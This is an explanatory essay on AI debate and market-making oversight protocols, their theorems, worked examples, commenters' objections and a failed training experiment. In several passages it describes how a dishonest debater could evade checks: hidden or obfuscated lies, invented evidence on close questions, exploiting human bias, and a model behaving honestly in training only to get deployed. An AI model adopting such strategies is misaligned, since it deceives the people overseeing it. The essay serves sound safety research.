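Every round except the last is scored without a human. The score depends on whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave the claim before Alice split it. Suppose Bob says there is a 30% chance that a drug is safe, but his probabilities for the subclaims together imply 80%. On average, Alice gains 0.5 times the weight of that round if she said that 30% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.

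In symbols, Alice's reward in round k is

r^k · s · (v − p), with r = 1/ρ.

Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and s is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. To find v, the protocol samples answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and sets v to 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. In the last round, v is the human verdict instead. ρ measures how fragile an argument may be.

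Rounds count down from d to 0, so the weights grow as the debate gets closer to the human. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, they are:

| Stage | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Alice's answer with Bob's first probability | 1/256 |
| Round 3 | Bob's first probability with his next ones | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | The same, one level down | 1/16 |
| Round 1 | The same, one level further down | 1/4 |
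| Last round | Bob's probability with the human verdict | 1 |

In the opening, Alice receives the full 1/256 if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches her own, so on average she gets 1/256 times the probability Bob gives to her answer.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice again argues that the number nobody can factor is prime, this time by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each contains no factor. As before, Bob knows that exactly one of her ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

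Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice earns nothing in the opening. He then gives each of the ten subclaims a 1/10 chance of being the false one, so he puts 90% on each range being free of factors. If Alice picks a range, says 90% is too low, and the human checks it immediately, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, which averages to zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages to zero. If she splits the range into ten again, the chance that the piece she picks contains the flaw falls to 1 in 100, and she still cannot tell which way Bob is wrong.

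Unlike in recursive debate, Bob only has to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If he treated the ten claims as independent, each 90% likely, they would all be true 35% of the time. That contradicts the 0% he gave the main claim, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency. Bob therefore has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, here 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and only the combinations with exactly one false claim can have a probability above zero.

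If Alice secretly knew the factor, however, she could pick the range that contains it, say that Bob's 90% is too high, and collect 0.9. When a reader raised this case in a comment on the announcement, Irving replied that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows. Irving hoped to ensure this by using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. An estimator weaker than the prover, or a different kind of model, might not be protected against this strategy.

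### Stability and the honest prover

An honest Alice faces the opposite problem, a Bob who denies the truth. She benefits from his denial only if it forces him into errors that she can point to further down the decomposition, and stability guarantees that it does.

A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, giving each subclaim a random answer that is wrong with probability at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and each is wrong 1% of the time but never at the same time as another, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is about 4 regardless of how many subclaims there are.

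Suppose the right answer is yes, Alice says yes, and Bob gives yes a probability of only 20%. His error is 0.8, and with the weights above he gains 0.8/256, or about 0.003, from it in the opening. If his next probabilities are honest, they contradict his first one by 0.8 in a round with weight 1/64, so he loses 0.0125. He can avoid this loss by skewing his probabilities for the subclaims too. But with ρ = 4, an error of 0.8 in the claim requires an error of at least 0.2 in some subclaim. If he keeps skewing his probabilities at each level, the error is at least 0.05 one level down and at least 0.0125 at the bottom, where a human exposes it and the penalty has full weight.

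The error shrinks by at most a factor of four each round, while the stakes grow by a factor of four. Bob loses at least 0.0125 by lying, wherever he stops, which is four times the loss he avoided. This is why the reward rule sets r to 1/ρ.

The completeness theorem turns this into a guarantee. It assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and that her decomposition is ρ-stable. An honest Alice then earns at least

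1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. Either assumption may fail on a small fraction γ of questions, in which case the guarantee covers all but 2γ of them.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256, or about 0.004, in a game whose last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. With six rounds of splitting, it would be 1/16,384. Honesty earns only slightly more reward, and training has to detect that small difference.

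### What the estimator has to compute

The soundness theorem covers a lying Alice. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance for Bob's imperfections. If Alice is wrong about everything, she gets at most η. This guarantee does not require her arguments to be stable, or her subclaims to be ones that anybody can answer.

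The computation that is enough for Bob is of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question, and Bob may consult Alice's model at every step. The exponential term comes from having to weigh every combination of answers. Each additional subclaim makes the bound more than eight times larger, so the theorem is useful only if q stays small.

The allowance η also has to be much smaller than the honest margin. If η is 1% of 1/256, then 1/η² is about 655 million. With ten subclaims per round, three rounds and a question of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 6 × 10²², not counting a constant factor that it omits. The complete tree has only 1,000 leaves, so Bob could check them all.

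The theorem guarantees a reduction in work only for much larger trees. Another level of splitting makes the tree q times larger, but it makes the bound on Bob's work about ρ² times larger, because η has to shrink along with the margin. At ρ = 4, the bound therefore grows more slowly than the tree only if each claim has more than 16 subclaims, and then the exponential term is at least 2⁵¹. This is an upper bound, though, and a trained model might estimate well with far less computation.

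The proof also doesn't give a usable way to find such a Bob. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. Each step then takes a test, built from Alice's own abilities, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, and adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left, and Alice can no longer benefit from Bob's errors. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, so training would have to find it some other way.

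### True arguments that fail

An honest Alice can fail to earn the guaranteed margin when her argument is true but fragile. Suppose she has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the debate has one round of splitting with ρ set to 4. She should earn at least 1/16, or 0.0625. Instead, Bob gives her conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, with a 1% chance that it is any given step. These probabilities are consistent with each other. Whichever step Alice picks, the human confirms it, and she earns only 0.01 because Bob had already given that step a 99% chance of being correct.

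Bob gave the same kind of answer to the false claim about the prime, when he was honestly uncertain. Here he is lying, but the protocol offers no good way to distinguish the two cases. Barnes and Christiano had described the same difficulty in recursive debate.

The protocol discounts all fragile arguments, including true ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. If a question has no stable argument, the prover's payoff should fall below the known threshold, so developers would know that training has not worked. This is better than rewarding a lie, but it means the protocol could not answer some questions even when both debaters know the answer.

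It is unclear how many questions this affects. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. A judge would then need to know that the evidence is independent, which can be hard to establish even for three pieces. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, but debaters could be required to write proofs that a computer can check and to use probabilities only for messier claims about the world.

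Both kinds of argument still depend on the human in the last round. One reader of the announcement asked what would happen if people systematically rated unpleasant claims as improbable. Alice could then choose subclaims that exploit the bias, and Bob would lose either by disagreeing with the human or by contradicting himself. Irving called this a big issue and answered that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if people worked through the entire tree. Irving gave the example of people's optimism about new safety schemes, which matters because many organizations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research.

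### What the equilibrium promises

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, chooses and commits to a strategy with the other player's best response in mind. Together, the two theorems show that in every such equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 1%, that is more than 95%.

The conditions are strict because each scales with the small margin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice's decompositions may be unstable on at most one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to questions with subclaims she cannot answer. The result still holds if players fall short of their best payoffs, but only by less than 1/25,600.

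Training should imitate the order of play by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a well-prepared opponent. Developers can then also use Alice's payoff as a test, since a payoff near 1/ρ^(d+1) means that she is mostly right. If Bob is poorly trained, a high payoff may only mean that she has found his mistakes.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, lists two weaknesses of this guarantee. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so an individual answer can be wrong even when training succeeds. Second, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways. Training would be more stable and easier to carry out if honesty were a dominant strategy, meaning the best policy against every opponent.

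### How far it answers the original problem

Elizabeth Barnes, who had encountered obfuscated arguments in the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement. But Barnes did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods based on recursive decomposition, and called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

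Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked why, since the new protocol seemed to leave obfuscation as a problem only for completeness. Barnes replied that it had always been a problem of completeness, because a judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognizing honest arguments that are also long and fragile. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post.

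This objection seems right about what the protocol leaves unsolved. Soundness still has some value, because recursive debate could reward a liar, whereas prover-estimator debate with a good enough estimator does not. According to its announcement, the work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. For instance, the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Or a new protocol might detect whether the debaters could tell which branch contained a flaw if there were one.

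Irving agreed with Barnes and said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau proposed a dataset of questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for such arguments would look like.

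### Training language models in the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

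Guan and Hou started the prover and the estimator as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion. They trained the estimator in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 or 0). They updated the prover every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

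Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its behavior has moved, stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better, even though the 8-billion-parameter model trained for four days.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows some of what went wrong. The first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. Guan and Hou think these problems made each other worse, since incoherent subclaims led to unreliable verdicts, which gave both models less to learn from.

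Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. They themselves list model size and computing power among the likely causes. A run of 100 iterations also updates the prover only about 20 times, so the flat KL divergence may just mean that training had barely begun. The flat divergence is also hard to reconcile with their abstract, which says that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

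The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. The theorem assumes a prover that can answer its own subclaims and an estimator that responds almost perfectly, and the models met neither assumption. Guan and Hou also used different rewards. They scored the estimator against verdicts on individual subclaims instead of using the weights that grow toward the last round, and they rewarded the prover partly for reaching correct answers. In real use, nobody would have reliable verdicts on all those subclaims.

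Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and built no test with hidden flaws, so their results provide no evidence about obfuscation. They planned to compare the method with a single model and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report no accuracy figures for either. They do not regard the results as a refutation. They recommend making the verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and testing obfuscation only once both models can learn in the game.

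## Debate that rejects fragile arguments

Prover-estimator debate protects against obfuscated arguments only if Bob can give nearly perfect probabilities for Alice's subclaims, and nobody has yet shown how to train such a Bob. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) describes a protocol in which he does not have to estimate anything. Bob looks only at the structure of Alice's argument. If just a few wrong subclaims could overturn her conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

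### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subanswers. Li and colleagues call this rule an aggregator. One aggregator is that a claim is true if all its subclaims are true. Another is that a claim is true if most published papers support it. The aggregator has to give the right answer whenever the subanswers are right, and a person has to be able to confirm this. It may exclude ways of splitting a question that are valid but hard to check, and a debater who proposes an excluded split loses.

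Alice first answers the question yes or no. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and commits to an answer for each. If her answers don't combine into the answer she has already given, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice must now defend the answer she gave to it.

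After d rounds, the remaining claim is small enough for a person to answer. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose Alice again claims that the number nobody can factor is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. One false subclaim would overturn her conclusion, so the split has a sensitivity of 10. This exceeds ρ = 4, so she loses at once, and Bob doesn't have to work out which range contains the factor.

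### Ninety-nine papers

The measure of sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

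fbs = min Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in each sensitive block.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Its solution also gives Bob's strategy, which is to pick subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a claim, and Alice says 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong to overturn her conclusion, since that would leave 49, one short of a majority. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others zero, so any 17 of the 66 weigh 1 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The total can't be smaller, because every group of 17 has to weigh at least 1 and the average group holds 17/66 of the weight on those 66 papers.

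If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong answer would overturn her conclusion. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Wrong answers needed to overturn her | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a wrong answer if her conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 65 | 16 | 4.1 | 24.6% |
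| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 25.8% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 50.5% |

With ρ = 4, Bob accepts a count of 66 but not 65. Suppose only 49 papers really support the claim. Alice could reach 50 with a single lie, but Bob would reject that count. To get past him, she has to say at least 66, which takes at least 17 lies. Bob's calculation doesn't locate any of them, but a random pick then has more than a one-in-four chance of finding one.

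Bob never checks the papers that Alice says do not support the claim, because errors there could only strengthen her conclusion. Chen and colleagues' protocols use one AI without an opponent and rely on a cruder condition, which counts errors as a share of all the answers. This is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over all 99 papers, which gives a total of 99/17, or about 5.8.

The idea predates AI debate. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson analyzed a verifier who receives a claimed string of bits, checks randomly chosen bits against the real string, and rejects if any differ. Alice's list of answers takes the place of the claimed string.

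### Why a liar loses

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and her split has passed both checks. The proof that Bob has a good chance of catching her takes three steps:

- At least one of her subanswers is wrong, because correct subanswers would have combined into the correct answer.
- Reversing all her wrong subanswers would make every subanswer correct, and so would reverse the conclusion. The wrong subanswers therefore form a sensitive block.
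- The weights in that block add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a wrong subanswer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, she faces the human with a false answer with probability at least

ρ^(−d).

Failing a check along the way only makes her lose sooner.

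With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the probability is 1/64 per run. A liar would usually survive one run, but each new run gives Bob new random choices that Alice can't predict from earlier runs. Her chance of surviving n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 191 runs. The human answers one question per run, so 191 in total, compared with 99³ = 970,299 for checking every leaf of a full tree with three levels of 99 subclaims.

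An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. She has to answer 297 subclaims per run and know the answers without working through the tree below each one. The earlier protocol had the same requirement. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Irving explained that without this requirement, a debater could use an algebraic trick to rewrite any question so that it has plenty of independent evidence. The argument would then look robust even if Alice could not answer the new subclaims.

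### Chains of necessary steps

If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is q. Developers could let such arguments through by raising ρ to q, but sampling would then save no work. With ten subclaims per split and three levels, Bob would catch a lie with probability at least 1/1,000 per run, so 95% confidence would take 2,995 runs, while the whole tree has only 1,000 leaves.

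Denying such a conclusion is much easier. If Alice says that a proof fails at step 7, only her answer about step 7 matters, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob goes straight to that step.

Splitting a long proof into fewer parts at a time does not help either. If Alice cuts a proof with 64 necessary steps in half six times, each split has a sensitivity of 2 and passes Bob's check at ρ = 4. But his chance of reaching a single false step is 1/2⁶, or 1/64, the same as if he picked one of the 64 steps at random. Alice could also get past Bob in the factoring example by splitting the range into two parts each time instead of ten. She would need about a thousand rounds to reach single numbers, and Bob would have almost no chance of finding the factor. Developers therefore have to limit the depth of the debate as well as the sensitivity of each split.

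In another comment under the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. The quantity ρ^d roughly measures this speed. By this measure, a short chain of necessary steps is practical to check, but a long one takes as much work as reading it in full.

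Debate can also tolerate a few fragile steps in an otherwise robust argument. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, expects most real arguments to contain at least one such step. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before presenting evidence, and a wrong interpretation would invalidate the rest of the argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs both the right interpretation and a majority of the 99 papers. The interpretation needs a weight of 1, which raises the sensitivity from about 3.9 to about 4.9. If this happens at all three levels, ρ has to be 5, and reaching 95% confidence takes 373 runs instead of 191.

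The Alignment Project also asks whether something like error correction, which lets computers work reliably with unreliable parts, could make fragile arguments robust. Simple redundancy would not be enough. Suppose Alice gives three separate ten-step proofs and the conclusion stands if at least two are sound. A liar needs one false step in each of two proofs, or 2 false steps out of 30. The sensitivity is 15, which is worse than the 10 for a single proof. Redundancy helps against independent accidents, because two proofs seldom fail together by chance, but a liar can make both fail. The Alignment Project expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than intentional ones, and suggests that an argument might need less stability if the aim is only to avoid intentional mistakes.

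### A guarantee for each question

The theorems for prover-estimator debate hold only on average over many questions, but the new theorem covers the worst case. Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d) in every run, whatever the question and however Alice lies. Developers could therefore run the debate 191 times on one important question after training. In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary for their protocol. Less than three months later, four of them published the worst-case result for a debate with different rules.

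Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that their stability condition is the same as a limit on fractional block sensitivity, calculated at the true subanswers. Nobody can check that condition directly during a debate, because nobody knows the true subanswers. The new protocol instead measures fragility by calculating the sensitivity at the answers Alice claims, which everyone can see. The two calculations agree when she is honest.

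Li and colleagues also simplify the incentives by showing that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, a stronger result than the earlier Stackelberg equilibrium. An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition wins every run whatever Bob does, so she cannot do better by lying. Bob can follow the same procedure against any strategy Alice uses.

That procedure might not require a trained model. The linear program has one condition for each sensitive block, so it can have exponentially many conditions, but for majority votes and chains of necessary steps the solution is a simple formula. With 99 subclaims, the corresponding bound on Bob's work in prover-estimator debate contains a factor of 2²⁹⁷.

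This leaves Bob with little of a critic's role, because he chooses at random even if he knows exactly where the lie is. The rules could instead let him go straight to any flaw he knows about and choose at random only when he knows of none, since an honest Alice wins whichever subclaims he picks. A knowledgeable Bob might then catch a lie in one run, and an ignorant one would still have the 1/64 chance.

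Training would still have to detect a small difference, because a liar can win up to 63 out of 64 runs. That gap of 1/64 is four times the margin of 1/256 that prover-estimator debate guarantees at the same settings.

### Close questions and shared mistakes

The incentive to be honest depends on a robust argument being available. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, and the debate has one level. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses because the sensitivity is 50. If she says 66, Bob picks one of her 16 false answers 24% of the time, so she wins 76% of the time. She would do almost as well by arguing for the wrong conclusion. If she says that only 33 papers support the claim, she lies about 17 papers and wins 74% of the time.

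Rewarding single runs could therefore teach Alice to invent evidence whenever a question is close. In prover-estimator debate, however, a good enough Bob keeps the average reward for false conclusions near zero even when no robust argument exists. Developers using the new protocol could let Alice decline to answer, and reward an answer only if it survived all 191 runs. A false conclusion would then succeed at most 5% of the time, so Alice would do better by declining than by arguing for one if declining earned more than 5% of the reward for a win.

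The proof also relies on every false conclusion having a false subclaim beneath it. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the agreed rule is that it does if most papers report that it does. All 66 papers may report that it works but use the same faulty data. Every subanswer is then correct, so Bob cannot find a false one however many times he looks, even though the conclusion is wrong.

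The Alignment Project warns about this kind of failure, in which an AI offers many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a source. The theorem rules it out by assuming that the aggregator is right whenever the subanswers are. In practice, the people who approve the aggregator would have to notice the problem, and the critic's random checks would not help if they missed it.

### Why no checker can do much better

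Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgments that such a debate needs. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, which sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with Alice, and may ask for at most m human judgments. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ under one set of human answers. Then for every such checker, there is another set of human answers that reverses the conclusion, yet changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

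m/ρ^d.

The proof is from the liar's perspective. If Alice has to falsify 17 of 66 papers, she can choose them at random, so each has only a 17/66 chance of being false. No matter how the checker divides its attention among the papers, some group of 17 receives at most 17/66 of it.

For other kinds of split, the proof uses a second linear program, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes as a packing problem. This program assigns weights to the sensitive blocks instead of the subclaims. It maximizes the total weight, subject to the limit that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. The two programs always have the same value, so the best strategy for hiding lies is exactly as effective as the best strategy for looking for them.

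Alice can hide her lies in the same way at every level. The shares multiply across levels, so some set of false leaves receives at most 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions. With m questions, the chance of asking about any of those leaves is at most m/ρ^d. If the checker asks about none of them, it sees exactly what it would see if Alice were honest.

A checker that errs with probability at most ε in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 5%, that is 58. The protocol uses 191, so a better one could reduce the human's work by at most about 70% on such a tree. The bound applies separately to each tree whose leaves contain different questions. If every leaf contained the same question, one answer would be enough.

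The model treats human judgment as a black box that answers the judge's questions with a yes or no and is correct by definition. If a real person misjudged 1% of the questions at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time, so a practical version could not reject an answer after a single loss.

### What could get past the bound

One possibility is to use what Bob knows. The bound counts every human judgment that the checker consults, including those Bob looks up himself. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from the actual human because Bob can check all 970,299 leaves using his own predictions of what a person would say. Li and colleagues hope for a less laborious method that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. Their proof does not rule this out if Bob's knowledge comes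 from somewhere other than questions to the black box.

Another possibility is to examine how human judgment is computed instead of treating it as a black box. In complexity theory, the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The method turns the computation into polynomials and tests them at random points, which requires a full description of every step. Applying it to human judgment would require reading the code that implements that judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

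It is more promising for other sources of information. Chen and colleagues show that if the source behaves like a low-degree polynomial, a single AI can prove its answer while the verifier consults the source only once. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, so this could help when an argument depends on looking up facts.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, change the source differently, by having it digitally sign every answer it gives. The AI then produces a short proof that it carried out the computation correctly using only signed answers, and anyone can check this proof without consulting the source again. The argument can be arbitrarily fragile, because Alice cannot change even one answer without forging a signature. Without signatures, their method still needs the argument to be robust and has to keep secret which answers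 the verifier will check.

Signatures suit databases and other automated services, which can easily answer millions of questions. They would save little human effort in a debate, because a person would first have to answer and sign every question that the argument uses. For the tree of 99 papers at each level, that could mean 970,299 human judgments, which the debate was supposed to avoid.

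## AI safety via market making

In debate, a person gives a verdict on one claim at the end of an argument. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposed training a model, M, to predict what a human, H, would ultimately believe about a question after hearing every relevant argument. An adversary, Adv, writes arguments and earns a reward for changing M's prediction. After training, developers discard Adv and deploy M to answer questions.

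### Rewarding a change of forecast

For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. M reads the question and forecasts the probability that H will finally answer yes.
2. Adv writes an argument. It can question M first to find out what would work.
3. M reads the argument and makes a new forecast. Adv writes another argument, and so on until the forecast stops changing or the allowed number of steps runs out.
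4. H reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Training minimizes one loss for each model at each step. If pₜ is M's forecast at step t, the losses are:

M: −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Adv: −|pₜ − pₜ₊₁|

M's loss is smallest when its forecast equals H's final answer, while Adv's is smallest when its argument moves that forecast as far as possible in either direction. M makes no forecast after the last argument, so H's final answer can be used instead.

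Suppose H wants to know whether a house is worth its asking price and finally settles on a probability of 0.70. With invented numbers, an early training run might look like this:

| Step | M's forecast | Adv's argument | Adv's reward | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Similar houses nearby sold for 10% more | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.80 | The foundation is cracked | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.25 | The seller has agreed to pay for the repair | 0.45 | 1.06 |
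| 4 | 0.70 | Nothing that changes the forecast | 0 | 0.61 |

M's last loss is 0.61, the lowest possible when p* is 0.70. It is above zero because H is still unsure. If M could learn to anticipate all three arguments, it would forecast 0.70 from the start, and Adv would gain nothing by making them.

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a trader with $10 can act to change the probability of yes. If the trader can raise it to 60%, the $10 buys 25 shares worth $15 on average. If the trader can instead lower it to 10%, the $10 buys 16.7 shares of no at 60 cents each, also worth $15 on average. The trader can profit from any change, and larger changes in the same direction bring more profit. A stable price therefore suggests that no available action would change the probability much. In Hubinger's scheme, M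 sets the price and Adv's actions are arguments.

A debate shows H the best cases for two positions, while in market making Adv can argue for any position at any step. Hubinger therefore expected M's final forecast to be at least as close to H's considered opinion as the outcome of a debate. The forecast could still be wrong, because a false argument might convince H more than any true one. When a commenter questioned this, Hubinger still thought market making probably handled the problem better than debate, but did not believe this very strongly.

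### Thinking one step ahead

Both models have to be myopic, meaning that they optimize only the reward for the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could earn more by wasting H's time. Suppose M's forecast is 0.5 and Adv can make a decisive argument that would move it to 0.9 for good. Making that argument immediately earns 0.4. An Adv that planned ahead could first make a misleading argument that moves the forecast to 0.7, then refute it, which moves the forecast back to 0.5, and only then make the decisive argument. That earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. A myopic Adv would make the decisive argument first, because it earns 0.4 at that step and the misleading one earns only 0.2.

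Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would not work, because the liar would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger accepts that market making has the same weakness and so needs a myopic model, but argues that nearly every other method needs some form of myopia too. In amplification, for example, a model that planned ahead might answer in ways that make the person consulting it easier to predict.

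M could do the same here, because its forecasts influence which arguments Adv makes and so what H ends up believing. If M were optimized for accuracy at later steps too, it might steer H toward an opinion that is easy to predict. A myopic M would be optimized only for the accuracy of its current forecast.

Hubinger also thinks myopia at each step would be easier to check than the myopia that debate needs. A debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate but must not plan across debates, because it might then argue honestly in training to get deployed and behave differently afterwards. An inspector would therefore have to find out how far ahead the debater plans, whereas in market making any planning beyond the present step would be a warning sign.

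Cross-examination is meant to stop Adv from lying. Each argument comes with a copy of Adv saved when it wrote the argument. Suppose Adv lied about the seller agreeing to pay for the repair. At the next step, Adv can question the saved copy and show H that the copy's answers about the agreement contradict each other. If the forecast falls from 0.70 back to 0.25, Adv earns 0.45 for exposing its own lie. M should eventually learn that Adv always exposes its own lies, and lies would then no longer move M's forecast.

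This does nothing to keep M honest, and M is the model that developers deploy. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term, borrowed from relaxed adversarial training, to M's loss. H uses M's answers to help judge whether M is still myopic, and the loss increases if H decides it isn't. A similar term applies to Adv. Hubinger hopes that M will become a better assistant to H as training improves its forecasts, provided that training includes many questions about oversight. But because M helps H check M, a fault in M could both corrupt its answers and keep H from noticing.

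### Adding numbers two at a time

In its basic form, the scheme relies on critique alone, because H has to reach the right conclusion by reading what Adv writes. Rohin Shah argued in the comments on the post that this makes market making weaker than debate. Market making resembles NP, since it works only when Adv can supply an argument short enough for H to check, while debate resembles PSPACE.

In Shah's example, H has to sum a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. A debate over 1,024 numbers could repeatedly halve the list, as in the prime-counting example, and in about ten rounds reach a claim that H can check. In market making, H has no reason to believe what Adv says about the sum of half the list, so Adv would have to show all 1,023 additions.

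Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's answers to smaller questions, and this is how decomposition enters the scheme. An earlier version of the procedure had shown Adv only M's current forecast, and Hubinger changed it so that Adv could ask M anything. For the list of numbers, H accepts only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M answers x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

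For example, M might have to sum the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If M gives a wrong answer for a list containing only one of these numbers, Adv can earn a reward by correcting it, so M has to learn the right answer for each. After that, the only argument H will accept for the list 3, 5 is one that cites 3 and 5 and gives 8. M has to answer 8, or Adv can earn a reward by making that argument. In the same way, M has to answer 9 for the list 2, 7. For the whole list, the only argument H will then accept cites 8 and 9, so M has to answer 17.

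The general proof is by induction. If M is right about every list shorter than n, the only argument H accepts about a list of n numbers leads to the correct sum. An M that Adv cannot exploit must therefore give that sum immediately. H checks at most one addition per question, however long the list, but training must make M right about 2,046 shorter lists before M can be relied on for the list of 1,024.

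This closely resembles amplification, except that Adv, not H, chooses the smaller questions, and Adv's reward depends on how much those questions change M's forecast.

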